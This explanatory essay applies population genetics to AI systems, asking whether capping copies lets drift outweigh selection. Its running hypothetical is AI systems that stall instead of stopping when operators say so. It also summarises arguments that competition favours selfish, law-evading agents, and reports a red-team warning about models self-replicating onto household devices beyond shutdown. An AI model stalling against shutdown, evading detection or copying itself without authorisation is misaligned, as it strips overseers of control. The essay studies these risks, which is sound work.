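# Genetic drift in small capped AI populations

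## Selection, random drift and limits on copying AI

Genetic drift is change in the make-up of a population caused by chance differences in which individuals leave offspring. Natural selection is change that occurs because some individuals' traits lead them to leave more offspring. Both can occur without genes, in anything that produces successors resembling itself with some differences. AI systems roughly fit that description. Companies run copies of a trained model on thousands of machines, and they build the next model partly out of the last one. Some researchers fear that competition among such systems will favour those whose values serve their own spread. Others, mostly for separate reasons, have called for limits on how AI systems copy themselves. Biologists have known since the 1920s and 1930s that chance matters more in small populations than in large ones, so a strict limit on the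 number of AI systems, a *copy cap*, might weaken selection by keeping the population small.

### Ten systems, two dispositions

Take ten AI systems that a company runs side by side. Five of them stop work when an operator tells them to, and the other five stall. These two dispositions are *variants*, heritable versions of one trait, and the difference between them is all the variation the group contains. Every month the company retires all ten and starts ten new ones, each a copy of one of the old ten, disposition included. That is inheritance, and a system together with its successors makes up a *lineage*. (Real successors also differ from their parents. Any heritable change of that kind, accidental or designed, is a *mutation*. The example leaves mutation out.)

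Suppose the company picks the parent of each new system by lot, so that one old system may have three copies next month and another none. The most likely result is another five-five split, but that happens only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, the split is seven to three or more lopsided. Each draw starts from the latest split and nothing pulls the numbers back towards the old one, so they drift until one disposition has all ten systems. Biologists call this *fixation*. After that the split no longer changes, because if all ten systems stall, every copy stalls too. From an even start, fixation takes a little over a year on average, and either disposition is equally likely to take over. A disposition that begins in one system out of ten has a one-in-ten chance of taking over, even if it is no better at anything.

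This is drift, and it is stronger in smaller groups. A typical draw from an even split moves the balance by about 16 percentage points with ten systems, but only about 1.6 points with a thousand, where fixation takes more than a thousand months. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn, a picture that goes back to a 1932 model by Dubinin and Romaschoff. The larger the handful, the closer its proportions are likely to be to the urn's.

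Selection begins when a system's disposition affects its chance of being copied. Suppose stalling systems finish more tasks because they lose less time to interruptions, and the company considers finished tasks when choosing which systems to copy. Suppose also that, for each new slot, a given stalling system is twice as likely as a given compliant one to be the parent. The stalling systems' *advantage*, the proportional difference in reproduction between two variants, is then 100 per cent. This is an advantage only in being copied, since these systems are worse for the operator. From an even start, the company should expect between six and seven stalling systems next month. With only ten draws, however, the number of stalling systems still falls in about one such month out of thirteen, even with an advantage this large.

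### Drift as a process and drift as an outcome

In that unlucky month, the favoured variant declined by chance even though the company was choosing by performance, so the month resembles both drift and selection. The philosopher John Beatty raised this problem in 1984 and concluded that the two concepts are hard to distinguish when results are improbable. In 2002, Roberta Millstein responded by defining both by their causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that drift is a sampling process in which heritable physical differences are causally irrelevant to who reproduces more, and selection is one in which they are causally relevant. Fluctuating numbers, the loss of a variant and fixation are outcomes that either process can produce. On her account, the unlucky month was selection with an unlikely result, because the company was still choosing by performance.

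The distinction between selection and drift matters in practice because people usually see the outcome and have to guess at the process. Biologists have argued since the 1950s about why the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* has mostly pink shells in some populations and mostly yellow or brown shells in others. Local conditions may favour different colours, or the differences may have arisen by chance, and the colours alone are not enough to tell which. Similarly, someone who saw ten AI systems stalling could not tell from that alone whether selection or drift was responsible.

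A copy cap changes the sample size but not the company's reasons for preferring one system to another. On Millstein's definitions, a cap by itself therefore never turns a selection process into a drift process. At most, it makes the results of selection so noisy that they resemble the results of drift. Population geneticists generally mean this when they say that drift outweighs selection, which happens, roughly, when population size multiplied by advantage is small. A company that wanted drift as a process would have to choose successors by lottery, which few companies seem likely to do.

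### Why competition might favour selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

"Selfish" is a technical term here for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent has any selfish intention. Hendrycks's example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The usage is very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument more briefly, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this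 reduces human control. That standard would also cover a good deal of ordinary commercial success.

Hendrycks supports his premise about AI development with three conditions formulated by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. These are *variation* among individuals, *retention*, which means later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones, and *differential fitness*, which means different variants spread at different rates. He thinks AI systems easily meet all three, because many firms will adapt many agents to different jobs, developers build new systems from old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others. An appendix adds the stricter requirement that a trait must correlate with leaving more information behind, partly because the trait itself plays a causal role. Millstein distinguished selection from drift in much the same way. If the compliant and stalling systems differ in number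 only because of a lottery, compliance and stalling played no causal role in the difference.

The premise about selfishness rests on which traits succeed in competition. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get *caught* breaking it. The second agent may behave lawfully nearly all the time, but it can break the law when doing so is advantageous, so over time it does better and rivals copy it. Systems that are hard to remove also tend to persist, because operators will switch off an easily removed system sooner than one they have built into their daily operations. Because a generation of AI systems could last minutes where a human one lasts decades, even modest differences would have time to add up.

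Hendrycks regards the existence of selection as settled once the three conditions hold. What remains open, for him, is its intensity, which he expects to be high if AIs adapt rapidly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic or international competition is intense. Anyone who thinks selection will be negligible, he writes, has to show that AIs will adapt slowly, that only a few distinct agents will exist, and that they will compete only weakly. (Whether AI development is Darwinian in the sense he needs is a further dispute.)

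A copy cap would keep the number of different agents small, which could weaken selection in two ways. First, selection would have fewer variants to act on. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician R. A. Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. Second, in a small enough group, a variant that gets copied more readily may still disappear by chance, as the stalling systems might after a few unlucky months. That would block the step from "companies copy this trait more" to "this trait takes over", on which the whole argument depends.

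A cap does not affect other steps in the argument. Undetected law-breaking is still advantageous. Hendrycks stresses that retention does not require copying, because a developer who imitates a rival's system, or reuses its training data and architecture, passes traits along without adding to anyone's count of copies. Competition also continues, and Hendrycks declines to separate natural selection from deliberate human choice, since people who choose among AIs under commercial pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. A company with only ten slots seems to have more reason to choose carefully what fills them. If so, the cap would increase the selective advantage while shrinking the population.

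### What a cap could limit

The simplest cap would limit running instances, which are working copies of a model on machines. Another would limit distinct versions. A world with three permitted models, each running on a million machines, has three million instances but only three versions. If all the instances of a model are identical, cutting them from a million to ten does not affect selection among dispositions, because the instances did not vary. Cutting the number of versions might affect it a lot. Which count matters depends on what varies and what successors inherit.

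*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) discussed limits on reproduction well before modern language models. Bostrom pointed out that AIs and "uploads" (human minds running as software) could reproduce almost instantly, with offspring that need no time to grow up. He thought an upload population might double in days or less. His reason for a cap was Malthusian and unrelated to drift. He argued that without social limits on reproduction, the population would grow faster than the economy and push average income down towards subsistence.

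Bostrom worried that evolutionary competition would eliminate the beings whose lives have value, such as conscious ones with time for play and friendship. He saw two possible remedies. The first was to stop unwanted variants from arising. He thought error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make copying errors negligible, but minds would still change through learning, growth and the recombination of their parts, and some of the original population might already have the unwanted preferences. He concluded that prevention could play only an auxiliary role, for instance through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. He preferred the second remedy, which was to change what reproduces well through taxes, subsidies and perhaps a ban on the most dangerous types. The measures he lists mostly affect which kinds of agent flourish, not the total number of agents.

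One of his arguments still applies to numerical caps. A local power that restrains its own agents loses ground to powers that do not, so selection then acts among the powers. He inferred that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. If one laboratory capped itself at ten systems while its competitors ran as many as they liked, drift might well outweigh selection inside the laboratory, but the competitors would still take its customers.

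More recent proposals would require human permission before an AI copies itself. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing under the name International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories of the resulting statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless humans explicitly approve and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI could not get round it by designing a successor. A later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks governments for an international agreement on clear and verifiable limits. Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate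 enterprise compliance* quotes the campaign's suggested prohibitions, which include deploying systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation.

Neither rule on self-copying limits the number of copies, so a company could approve a million and comply with both. Such rules change who chooses which systems get copied, and human approval is itself a form of selection. It may be a much better form, if the people approving care about safety and can tell which systems are safe. But there is no reason to expect it to produce drift. A numerical cap tight enough to do that would go well beyond what these groups have asked for.

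### Copies that nobody approved

Any cap also depends on AI systems not copying themselves undetected, and that assumption has become less certain. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, of the AI company Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small AI models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected household devices. In their tests, small models could already manage many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed a simplified version from start to finish. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match the stronger models' performance by the end of 2026. A self-replicating model would be hard to shut down because it has no central off switch, though it might spread slowly,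 with a doubling time of days. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic also called for stronger defences on systems that such agents might target.

Even if the number of copies doubles only once every three days, ten copies become more than ten thousand in a month, and selection can act far more effectively in a population of that size than in a group of ten. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* argues that once agents of this kind exist, evolutionary dynamics could make the threat escalate quickly. A cap that binds only law-abiding companies would not limit such a population.

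If a cap does hold, would a tight limit on numbers turn selection into drift, given how companies build AI systems and choose among them? And would drift be any safer, when a fair lottery in the ten-system example still ends half the time with every system stalling?

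## When chance outweighs a reproductive advantage

A company that copies its stalling AI systems twice as readily as its compliant ones will probably end up with only stalling systems. Population geneticists can calculate this probability, which depends on the number of systems and the size of the advantage. Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962) traces the first calculation to R. A. Fisher in 1922 and credits J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright with equivalent results soon afterwards.

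The standard models hold the number of individuals, N, constant, as a company would if it always filled its cap. The simplest versions describe *haploid* organisms, such as many bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene. An AI system copied from a single predecessor resembles a haploid organism. Humans and fruit flies are *diploid*, meaning they carry two copies, one from each parent. The result is much the same for diploid organisms, but people write it quite differently.

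### Two ways to replace a population

The *Wright-Fisher model* is the monthly lottery of the ten-system example, with N systems instead of ten. If a share x of the old generation carries some variant, each newcomer inherits it with probability x. The expected share in the new generation is therefore still x, but the actual share varies around it. One draw has a variance of x(1 − x), so N independent draws have a variance of Nx(1 − x). Turning the number of carriers into a share means dividing by N, which divides the variance by N². The result, as Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, give it, is

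variance of the new share = x(1 − x)/N

For an even split among ten systems, the variance is 0.025. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.16, which is the typical monthly move of 16 percentage points in the earlier example. With a hundred systems, the standard deviation is 5 points. Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues also simulated populations of several sizes, each starting from an even split. Every run with ten individuals ended in fixation, as did some runs with a hundred. No run with a larger population reached fixation before the simulations stopped.

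At each step of the *Moran model*, one individual reproduces and its copy replaces one that dies. Without selection, both are chosen at random. N such steps count as a generation. This model fits a company that retires systems one at a time, at irregular intervals, better than the monthly lottery does. It produces about twice as much drift per generation as the lottery, because luck also affects how long each individual lasts. Every system in the lottery serves exactly one month, whereas in the Moran model one system may survive for several generations and leave many copies while another disappears at the next step.

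### A variant with no advantage

Suppose one system out of N acquires a new variant that doesn't affect how often the company copies that system. If no further mutations occur, every system will eventually descend from one of the N systems running today. All N have the same chance of being that ancestor, so the new variant takes over with probability 1/N. A variant with several carriers takes over with a probability equal to its share of the population. This holds in both models.

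Many new variants disappear almost at once. In a Wright-Fisher population of ten, each member of the next generation is copied from a randomly drawn parent, so a variant with a single carrier has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 35 per cent, of leaving no copies. In a population of a thousand the chance is 37 per cent, so a larger population does not make a single new variant safer in its first generation.

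### Adding an advantage

Now let a carrier be r times as likely to reproduce as a non-carrier, where r = 1 + s. An advantage of 10 per cent means that s = 0.1 and r = 1.1. In the Moran model the number of carriers rises by one when a carrier reproduces and a non-carrier dies. It falls by one when a non-carrier reproduces and a carrier dies. Both events involve one individual of each kind, and they differ only in which kind reproduces. A rise is therefore always r times as likely as a fall, whether there are two carriers or ninety. (If a carrier replaces a carrier, nothing changes.)

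This is the position of a gambler who stakes one chip at a time, at slightly favourable odds, until he holds either all N chips or none. Write P(i) for the chance of fixation when there are i carriers. That chance must equal the weighted average of the chances after the next rise or fall, which works out as

r × [P(i + 1) − P(i)] = P(i) − P(i − 1)

In words, each extra carrier adds only 1/r times as much to the chance of fixation as the previous one did. The first adds P(1), the second P(1)/r, the third P(1)/r², and so on. Once all N individuals are carriers the chance is 1, so these contributions must add up to 1. Summing the series gives the chance that a single new carrier's variant takes over:

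P(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

If r = 1, the N contributions are equal and P(1) is 1/N, as before. Servajean and Bitbol (2023) note in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* that the formula is exact for the Moran model. The table below applies it to a variant that starts in one individual. The figures in brackets compare each chance with that of a variant with no advantage in a population of the same size.

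| Advantage | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 per cent (s = 0.01) | 0.105 (1.05 times) | 0.016 (1.6 times) | 0.0099 (9.9 times) |
| 10 per cent (s = 0.1) | 0.148 (1.5 times) | 0.091 (9.1 times) | 0.091 (91 times) |
| 100 per cent (s = 1) | 0.500 (5 times) | 0.500 (50 times) | 0.500 (500 times) |

A new variant with a 10 per cent advantage has a better chance of taking over among ten systems (0.148) than among a thousand (0.091), because among ten even a variant with no advantage has a one in ten chance. The multiples in brackets are a better guide to the strength of selection. The advantage raises the neutral chance by half among ten systems and 91-fold among a thousand. Even among a thousand, the favoured variant dies out ten times out of eleven, because it starts with one carrier, which may be unlucky. Selection in a large population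 is therefore effective over many new variants, but any particular one can still be lost.

In the bottom row, stalling systems have a 100 per cent advantage, as in the earlier example, and a single one among ten takes over in half of cases. A cap of ten does almost nothing to lower that chance, which is also 0.500 in a population of a thousand. If the company replaces all ten systems every month, as in the Wright-Fisher model, the chance rises to nearly four in five, because that method of replacement involves less luck.

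The same formula covers variants that reproduce less well. A single newcomer among nine rivals that have a 10 per cent advantage over it takes over with probability 0.063, compared with 0.1 for a neutral newcomer. Among 99 such rivals, its chance is about seven in a million. Such variants are therefore much more likely to take over small populations than large ones, whether or not people would want them removed.

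At the extreme, N = 1 and the formula gives a probability of 1 whatever r is. Each new version simply replaces the old one, and Servajean and Bitbol describe the result as a pure random walk. (A company that compared two candidates before choosing a successor would have brought selection back in, with a population of two for the duration of the comparison.)

### Why the product Ns matters

For the Wright-Fisher model there is no equally tidy exact formula. Kimura found an approximation by treating the share of carriers as a quantity that changes continuously. He needed only two properties of that change, its average and its variance per generation. An advantage s moves the share x upwards by about sx(1 − x) per generation, and drift gives it a variance of x(1 − x)/N in a haploid population. The chance of fixation depends on twice the average divided by the variance. The x(1 − x) cancels,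 which leaves 2Ns. For a single new carrier in a haploid population, the result is

(1 − e⁻²ˢ) / (1 − e⁻²ᴺˢ)

where e is about 2.718. When s = 0.1 this gives 0.21 for N = 10 and 0.18 for N = 1,000. The approximation assumes a large population and a small advantage. With s = 1 and a large population it gives 0.86, while the true Wright-Fisher value is close to 0.80.

Drift can move a variant's share much further than selection does in a single generation, but selection accumulates faster. In a population of ten systems split evenly between two variants, one with a 10 per cent advantage, selection moves the expected share by about 2.4 percentage points a month, while drift typically moves it by about 16 points in either direction. Over a hundred months of small steps, selection would move the share a hundred times as far as in one month, but drift would typically move it only ten times as far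 because random movements partly cancel. The outcome depends on whether selection has time to add up before chance eliminates one of the variants. That elimination takes a number of generations roughly proportional to the population size, N, so the cumulative effect of an advantage s is roughly proportional to Ns.

Different books put the threshold at Ns = 1, 2Ns = 1 or 4Ns = 1, mostly because they describe different models. In the Moran model the variance per generation is 2x(1 − x)/N, twice the Wright-Fisher figure, so Kimura's ratio is Ns. In a haploid Wright-Fisher population it is 2Ns. A diploid population of N individuals has 2N copies of each gene, which halves the variance and gives the 4Ns in Kimura's main example. His paper also includes a diploid case with 2Ns, because s there is the advantage of an individual with two copies of the favoured gene, and one copy can give half that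 advantage.

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* explains Haldane's rule of thumb that, in a large population, a single carrier with a small reproductive advantage s succeeds with a probability of about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number. More luck in reproduction increases that variance and so lowers the favoured variant's chance. The variance is about 1 in the Wright-Fisher model and 2 in the Moran model, which gives probabilities of about 2s and s.

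Under all these conventions, the crossover is at a population of very roughly 1/s. That is about a hundred individuals for a 1 per cent advantage, about ten for a 10 per cent advantage, and about one, the lowest possible cap, for a 100 per cent advantage.

### Effective population size

Real populations rarely satisfy either model. Their numbers change, and some individuals reproduce far more than others for reasons unrelated to the variant. Geneticists therefore calculate an *effective population size*, Ne, which is the size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population that would drift as much as the real one. Ne replaces the headcount in the exponent of Kimura's formula. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) extends the concept to traits that people learn from one another.

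A temporary fall in numbers, or *bottleneck*, lowers Ne a great deal. Drift in each generation is proportional to 1/N, so Ne is the reciprocal of the average of 1/N across generations. If a population has 1,000 members for nine generations and 10 members for one, the average of 1/N is (9 × 0.001 + 0.1)/10 = 0.0109, and Ne is 1/0.0109, or about 92. The ordinary average is 901. Deffner and colleagues compare a population of 1,000 that went through such a bottleneck with a stable one of 500. If one learner in ten invents a new variant, they expect about 41 variants in the first population and 223 in the second.

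Unequal reproduction has a similar effect. When the total stays constant, Ne is (N − 1) divided by the variance in the number of successors per individual. In the ten-system lottery that variance is 0.9, so Ne is 9/0.9 = 10, the actual population size. If the company instead picks two of the ten systems at random each month and draws every new system's parent from those two, the variance rises to 4.5 and Ne falls to 2. In general, if only R randomly chosen individuals pass anything on, Ne equals R, which Deffner and colleagues confirmed by simulation. If everyone copies one individual, Ne is 1 regardless of population size.

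Chance can also limit the spread of favoured variants. In the Wright-Fisher model, a new variant with a 10 per cent reproductive advantage in a population of a thousand systems is about 180 times as likely to take over as a neutral one if every system can be a parent. If chance first narrows the possible parents to ten each generation, it is only about twice as likely. In that case, a regulator who assumed that all thousand systems could be parents would badly overestimate the power of selection.

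The effective population size (Ne) can also exceed the headcount, so using the headcount can overestimate drift. If every system leaves exactly one successor, the variance in the number of successors is zero and there is no drift, however few systems there are. Deffner and colleagues cite a survey of species in which the ratio of Ne to headcount ranged from 0.19 in a pine to 3.69 in a mosquito. For humans, they give a genetic Ne of around 10,000 against a headcount of almost 8 billion, a gap that may be due to past bottlenecks. Traits in the same population can also have different effective sizes if they spread in different ways.

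### Buri's fruit flies

Peter Buri published the best-known laboratory test of these ideas in 1956. He used two variants of a gene that affects eye colour in fruit flies, *bw* and *bw75*. Flies with two copies of *bw*, two copies of *bw75* or one of each have visibly different eyes, so Buri could count the copies by looking. Lecture slides from Universität Mainz (2013) describe 105 populations, each of which he kept at 16 flies for 19 generations of about two weeks. According to a textbook caption from Macmillan, each population had eight males and eight females and began with the two variants at equal frequency, which means 16 copies of each.

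The populations started out alike and lived under the same constant conditions, yet they diverged. Some accumulated *bw75* and others lost it, and many eventually became fixed for one variant or the other. The outcome in any one population was unpredictable, but theory predicts the average rate at which variation should disappear. In an ideal population with 32 gene copies, the chance that two randomly chosen copies differ falls by 1/32 of its value each generation. Starting from 0.5, it should fall to about 0.27 after 19 generations.

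Buri's flies lost variation faster than that. Their rate of drift corresponded to about 23 gene copies, for which the predicted value after 19 generations is about 0.21, so the 16 flies had an effective population size of 11.5. The theory predicts such a shortfall if some flies leave more offspring than the ideal lottery would give them.

Because Buri kept every population at 16, his experiment shows drift in small populations but does not by itself show that drift weakens as populations grow. Rich and colleagues tested that in 1979 with flour beetles, in populations of 10, 20, 50 and 100 that each began with equal numbers of black and brown gene variants. Frequencies changed at every size, and the most extreme changes occurred in the populations of 10. (Experiments on groups of language-model agents, described later, look for a similar crossover.)

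*Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis* (2016) put the Wright-Fisher model to a more demanding statistical test, comparing it with another model of random change on a large dataset from an evolution experiment. The data were sufficient to identify Wright-Fisher drift. With a short series, a large population or sparse sampling, however, the two models may be impossible to tell apart. Anyone trying to recognise drift in a few generations of AI systems would face at least the problems of a short series and sparse sampling.

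### Selection and drift at the same time

Selection weakens gradually relative to chance as a population shrinks, and there is no size below which it stops. In the Moran model with a small advantage, the outcome depends on Ns, the population size multiplied by the advantage. A new variant's chance of fixation is about 1.05 times the neutral chance when Ns is 0.1, 1.6 times when Ns is 1, three times when Ns is 3, and ten times when Ns is 10. Biologists call a variant "effectively neutral" when Ns is well below 1, although selection still has a slight effect there.

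A variant that is already common shows more directly what a cap would achieve. Suppose half the systems stall and stalling brings a 10 per cent advantage. Among a hundred systems, stalling takes over more than 99 per cent of the time in both models. Among ten, it does so about 62 per cent of the time in the Moran model and 73 per cent in the Wright-Fisher model. A cap of ten would turn a near-certainty into something closer to a coin toss, though still a biased one. (How such biases add up over many successive changes is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

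Field biologists have found selection and drift acting on the same trait. Maxime Lamotte studied more than 900 snail populations and thought that camouflage gave some shell colours an advantage, but that the chance make-up of the first colonisers also mattered considerably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1954, Kerr and Wright concluded from laboratory work that accumulated random deviations could balance or even outweigh selection in small fly populations, according to a later fruit-fly study by Angus.

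Selection does not always prevail in a large population. Kimura also considered an advantage that varies at random between generations, as it might if customers' preferences kept changing. Suppose the advantage averages 1 per cent but typically swings about 30 percentage points either way. A variant carried by 1 per cent of an enormous population then has only about a 3 per cent chance of taking over, whereas with a steady 1 per cent advantage it would be almost certain to do so. A larger population does not help, because a bad generation affects all the carriers together. Wright at one stage counted such fluctuations as a form of drift, and other biologists objected. These fluctuations do not depend on how many copies exist, so a cap would neither create nor remove them.

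Small populations can adapt better than large ones for a while. Servajean and Bitbol modelled populations in which mutations are rare and combinations of traits matter, so there are several "peaks", or types that no single mutation can improve. They measured how well adapted a population is when it reaches its first peak from a random starting point. In their simplest set of models, larger populations did better on average, but in many others, particularly those with few peaks, an intermediate size did best. In a very large population only improvements spread, so it can get stuck on a poor peak, whereas drift sometimes carries a smaller population past it. Average adaptation still increased with population size in the long run, but a moderately tight cap might help an AI population find variants that are better at getting copied early on.

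## What population size and advantage mean for AI systems

Kimura's formula uses a population size, an advantage and a generation length. All three were fairly obvious in Buri's fruit flies. In AI development, each has several possible counterparts, and choosing the wrong one can reverse the conclusion about whether a cap would produce drift.

### A million instances, one variant

Every running instance of a model uses the same *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that largely determine how the model behaves. Suppose a company runs half a million instances each of a stalling version and a compliant version of a model, and stalling brings a 1 per cent advantage. The company decides how much hardware each version gets, and a lawsuit or a bad review affects all half a million instances of a version together. Only the two versions rise and fall independently, so N is closer to 2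 and Ns to 0.02. Counting every instance would put N at a million and Ns at 10,000, which would wrongly make selection look overwhelming.

It also does not matter which instance the next model comes from, because engineers start from a stored file of weights and any instance's copy of that file would work. Instances are a bit like the cells of a body, which divide many times although only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. A cap on the number of instances therefore does not have to end any lineage.

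Some instances differ, however. An agent may keep notes from one task to the next, or continue training while people use it. If later agents inherit those notes or altered weights, each agent is an individual in the evolutionary sense. N is then the number of agents that pass on notes or weights, and a generation might last hours.

### Three kinds of cap

A limit on distinct versions fits the theory more closely, and a regulator could apply it worldwide or to each developer separately.

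| What the cap limits | Population size (N) | One generation | What remains unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instances | The number of versions among them, unless instances pass on differences of their own | The time from one version to its successor, or perhaps hours for agents that inherit notes | Versions, as long as each has at least one instance |
| Distinct versions worldwide | At most the cap, and less if some versions have no successors | The time from one version to the next one built from it, probably months | Candidates that developers test and discard |
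| Versions per developer | The cap, within one developer; up to the cap times the number of developers, if designs spread between them | One developer's release cycle, or longer for a change to spread through the industry | Developers |

A cap on versions requires a definition of a version. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, people publish fine-tuned models (existing models they have trained further), adapters (small add-on modules that change a model's behaviour) and quantized models (which store the same weights less precisely). A quantized model probably behaves much like its parent, but an adapter could change a disposition completely. A rule that ignored adapters would leave much of the heritable variation uncapped.

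The per-developer cap has a different weakness, which is that its effect depends on how separate the developers are. Suppose twenty developers may keep five versions each, about half of all versions stall, and stalling brings a 10 per cent advantage. If the developers never copy one another or compete for customers, each is a separate population of five. By Kimura's approximation, stalling has about a 62 per cent chance of taking over such a population if it starts in half of it. If customers and engineers move freely between developers, the industry behaves more like one population of a hundred, in which stalling takes over almost every time. Real developers watch each other closely, so the single population of a hundred is probably the better guide.

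### How few models become parents

Even N = 100 could be too high if most versions never have successors. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a family network of 685,139 Hugging Face models in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. About 61,000 were base models with no recorded parent. Only 29,286 of the rest, or roughly one in twenty, had any recorded derivatives. The number of models with k derivatives falls roughly as k to the power −1.92. With an exponent that low, a few parents account for a large share of all derivatives, however many models there are. The largest connected family contains 43.7 per cent of the network.

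Downloads are similarly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 of the 851,000 models studied, about a third of one per cent, account for nearly half of all downloads. Concentration had declined for several years before rising again in 2025. But downloads are an imperfect measure of parentage, because people can use a model heavily without building anything on it.

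Lambert and Brand (*The ATOM Report*, 2026) measured parentage more directly, by counting whose language models other people adapt. In February 2026, the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba were the parents of 69 per cent of new derivatives, and Meta's Llama models were the parents of 11 per cent. These shares give a rough effective population size, Ne. If each successor's parent were drawn at random from N equally likely parents, two successors would share a parent with probability 1/N, so Ne is the reciprocal of that probability. The chance that two new derivatives both come from Qwen is 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.48. Including the other developers raises the chance of a shared source to about 0.5, so Ne is about 2.

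That figure treats each developer's models as one variant, which is too crude if dispositions differ among Qwen models. It also covers only one month. But it suggests that a trait that doesn't affect which models people build on could already be drifting quickly, even without a cap. Removing the hundreds of thousands of models that nobody builds on would hardly change Ne.

The network data also miss some of the most important lines of descent. Wei and colleagues point out that the site often does not link one major version of a model to the next, such as Qwen2 to Qwen3. The data also exclude models whose weights companies keep private.

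### How large the advantage might be

Biologists generally regard an advantage of a few per cent per generation as substantial, and Qwen's was much larger. According to Lambert and Brand, its share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The ratio of new Qwen derivatives to all others therefore rose from about 1:99 to 69:31, a 220-fold increase in 25 months, or about 24 per cent a month. If a generation lasts three months, the advantage is about 90 per cent per generation. The crossover population, 1/s, is then about one, so chance would not outweigh selection even under a very tight cap.

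This is the advantage of a whole family of products, which Alibaba kept improving and offered in many sizes, so it is little evidence of the advantage of any one disposition. It does show how strongly developers favour some models over others when they can compare them. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. A model can also lose most of its users and still have successors. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to various models, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 per cent to zero within a year, although the data cover only the ten most-used models each month. Llama nevertheless kept about a tenth of new derivatives.

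Selecting by test score can give a disposition an advantage. Suppose a company runs only one version at a time. It builds ten candidate successors, five that stall and five that comply, and keeps the one that scores highest on a test. Stalling adds one point to a candidate's score on average, while luck and unrelated differences make each candidate's score vary with a standard deviation of one point. If the company chose at random, it would pick a stalling candidate half the time. Choosing by score, it picks one about 86 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of roughly 500 per cent.

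The deployed population in this example is one, and under the Moran formula selection has no effect in a population that small. But while the company is choosing, the population that matters is the ten candidates. Limiting the number of candidates would not necessarily prevent selection either. The company could test challengers one at a time against its current version, replacing it whenever a challenger did better, and would never need more than two versions at once.

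If stalling adds only a tenth of a point, a stalling candidate wins about 54 per cent of the time, so whether the winner stalls is nearly random. A disposition's advantage depends on how much it changes the score relative to everything else that affects the score. Many values may hardly affect benchmark scores, but they can still spread by what biologists call *hitchhiking*, in which a trait becomes common because its carriers have some other advantage. If the most capable candidate happens to stall, stalling spreads with it. Chance has then largely decided whether the company's systems stall, even though the company selected strongly for capability.

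An AI system may have no single selective advantage, s, because competition can strongly favour some of its traits and leave others almost entirely to chance, even within the same company and under the same cap.

### When people design the changes

The standard formula gives the chance that an existing variant will spread, but in AI development, engineers often create a change because they expect it to help. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this in 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They treated each model's published description, including its licence, languages and intended task, as its DNA. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Small, random changes would have produced the opposite pattern, because each model would have changed independently. Instead,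 their changes went in the same direction, for instance from support for many languages towards English only.

The study is about descriptions, not behaviour, and does not show that values change in the same way. If they do, they have what geneticists call a mutation bias, which a small population does not weaken. Every lineage could acquire the same new trait even if chance alone determined which lineages survived.

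Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimated how much faster directed change could be. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and a change in the environment shifts the best mix from 40:60 to 60:40. They counted the generations a population needs to eliminate 99 per cent of the growth it loses by behaving in the old way:

- With natural selection alone, and one individual in 10,000 already behaving in the best way, it takes about 145 generations.
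- If the others can also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the result, it takes about 22.
- If they also produce one new variant of themselves per generation before learning, it takes 6.2. With ten variants, of which they keep the best, it takes 3.9.

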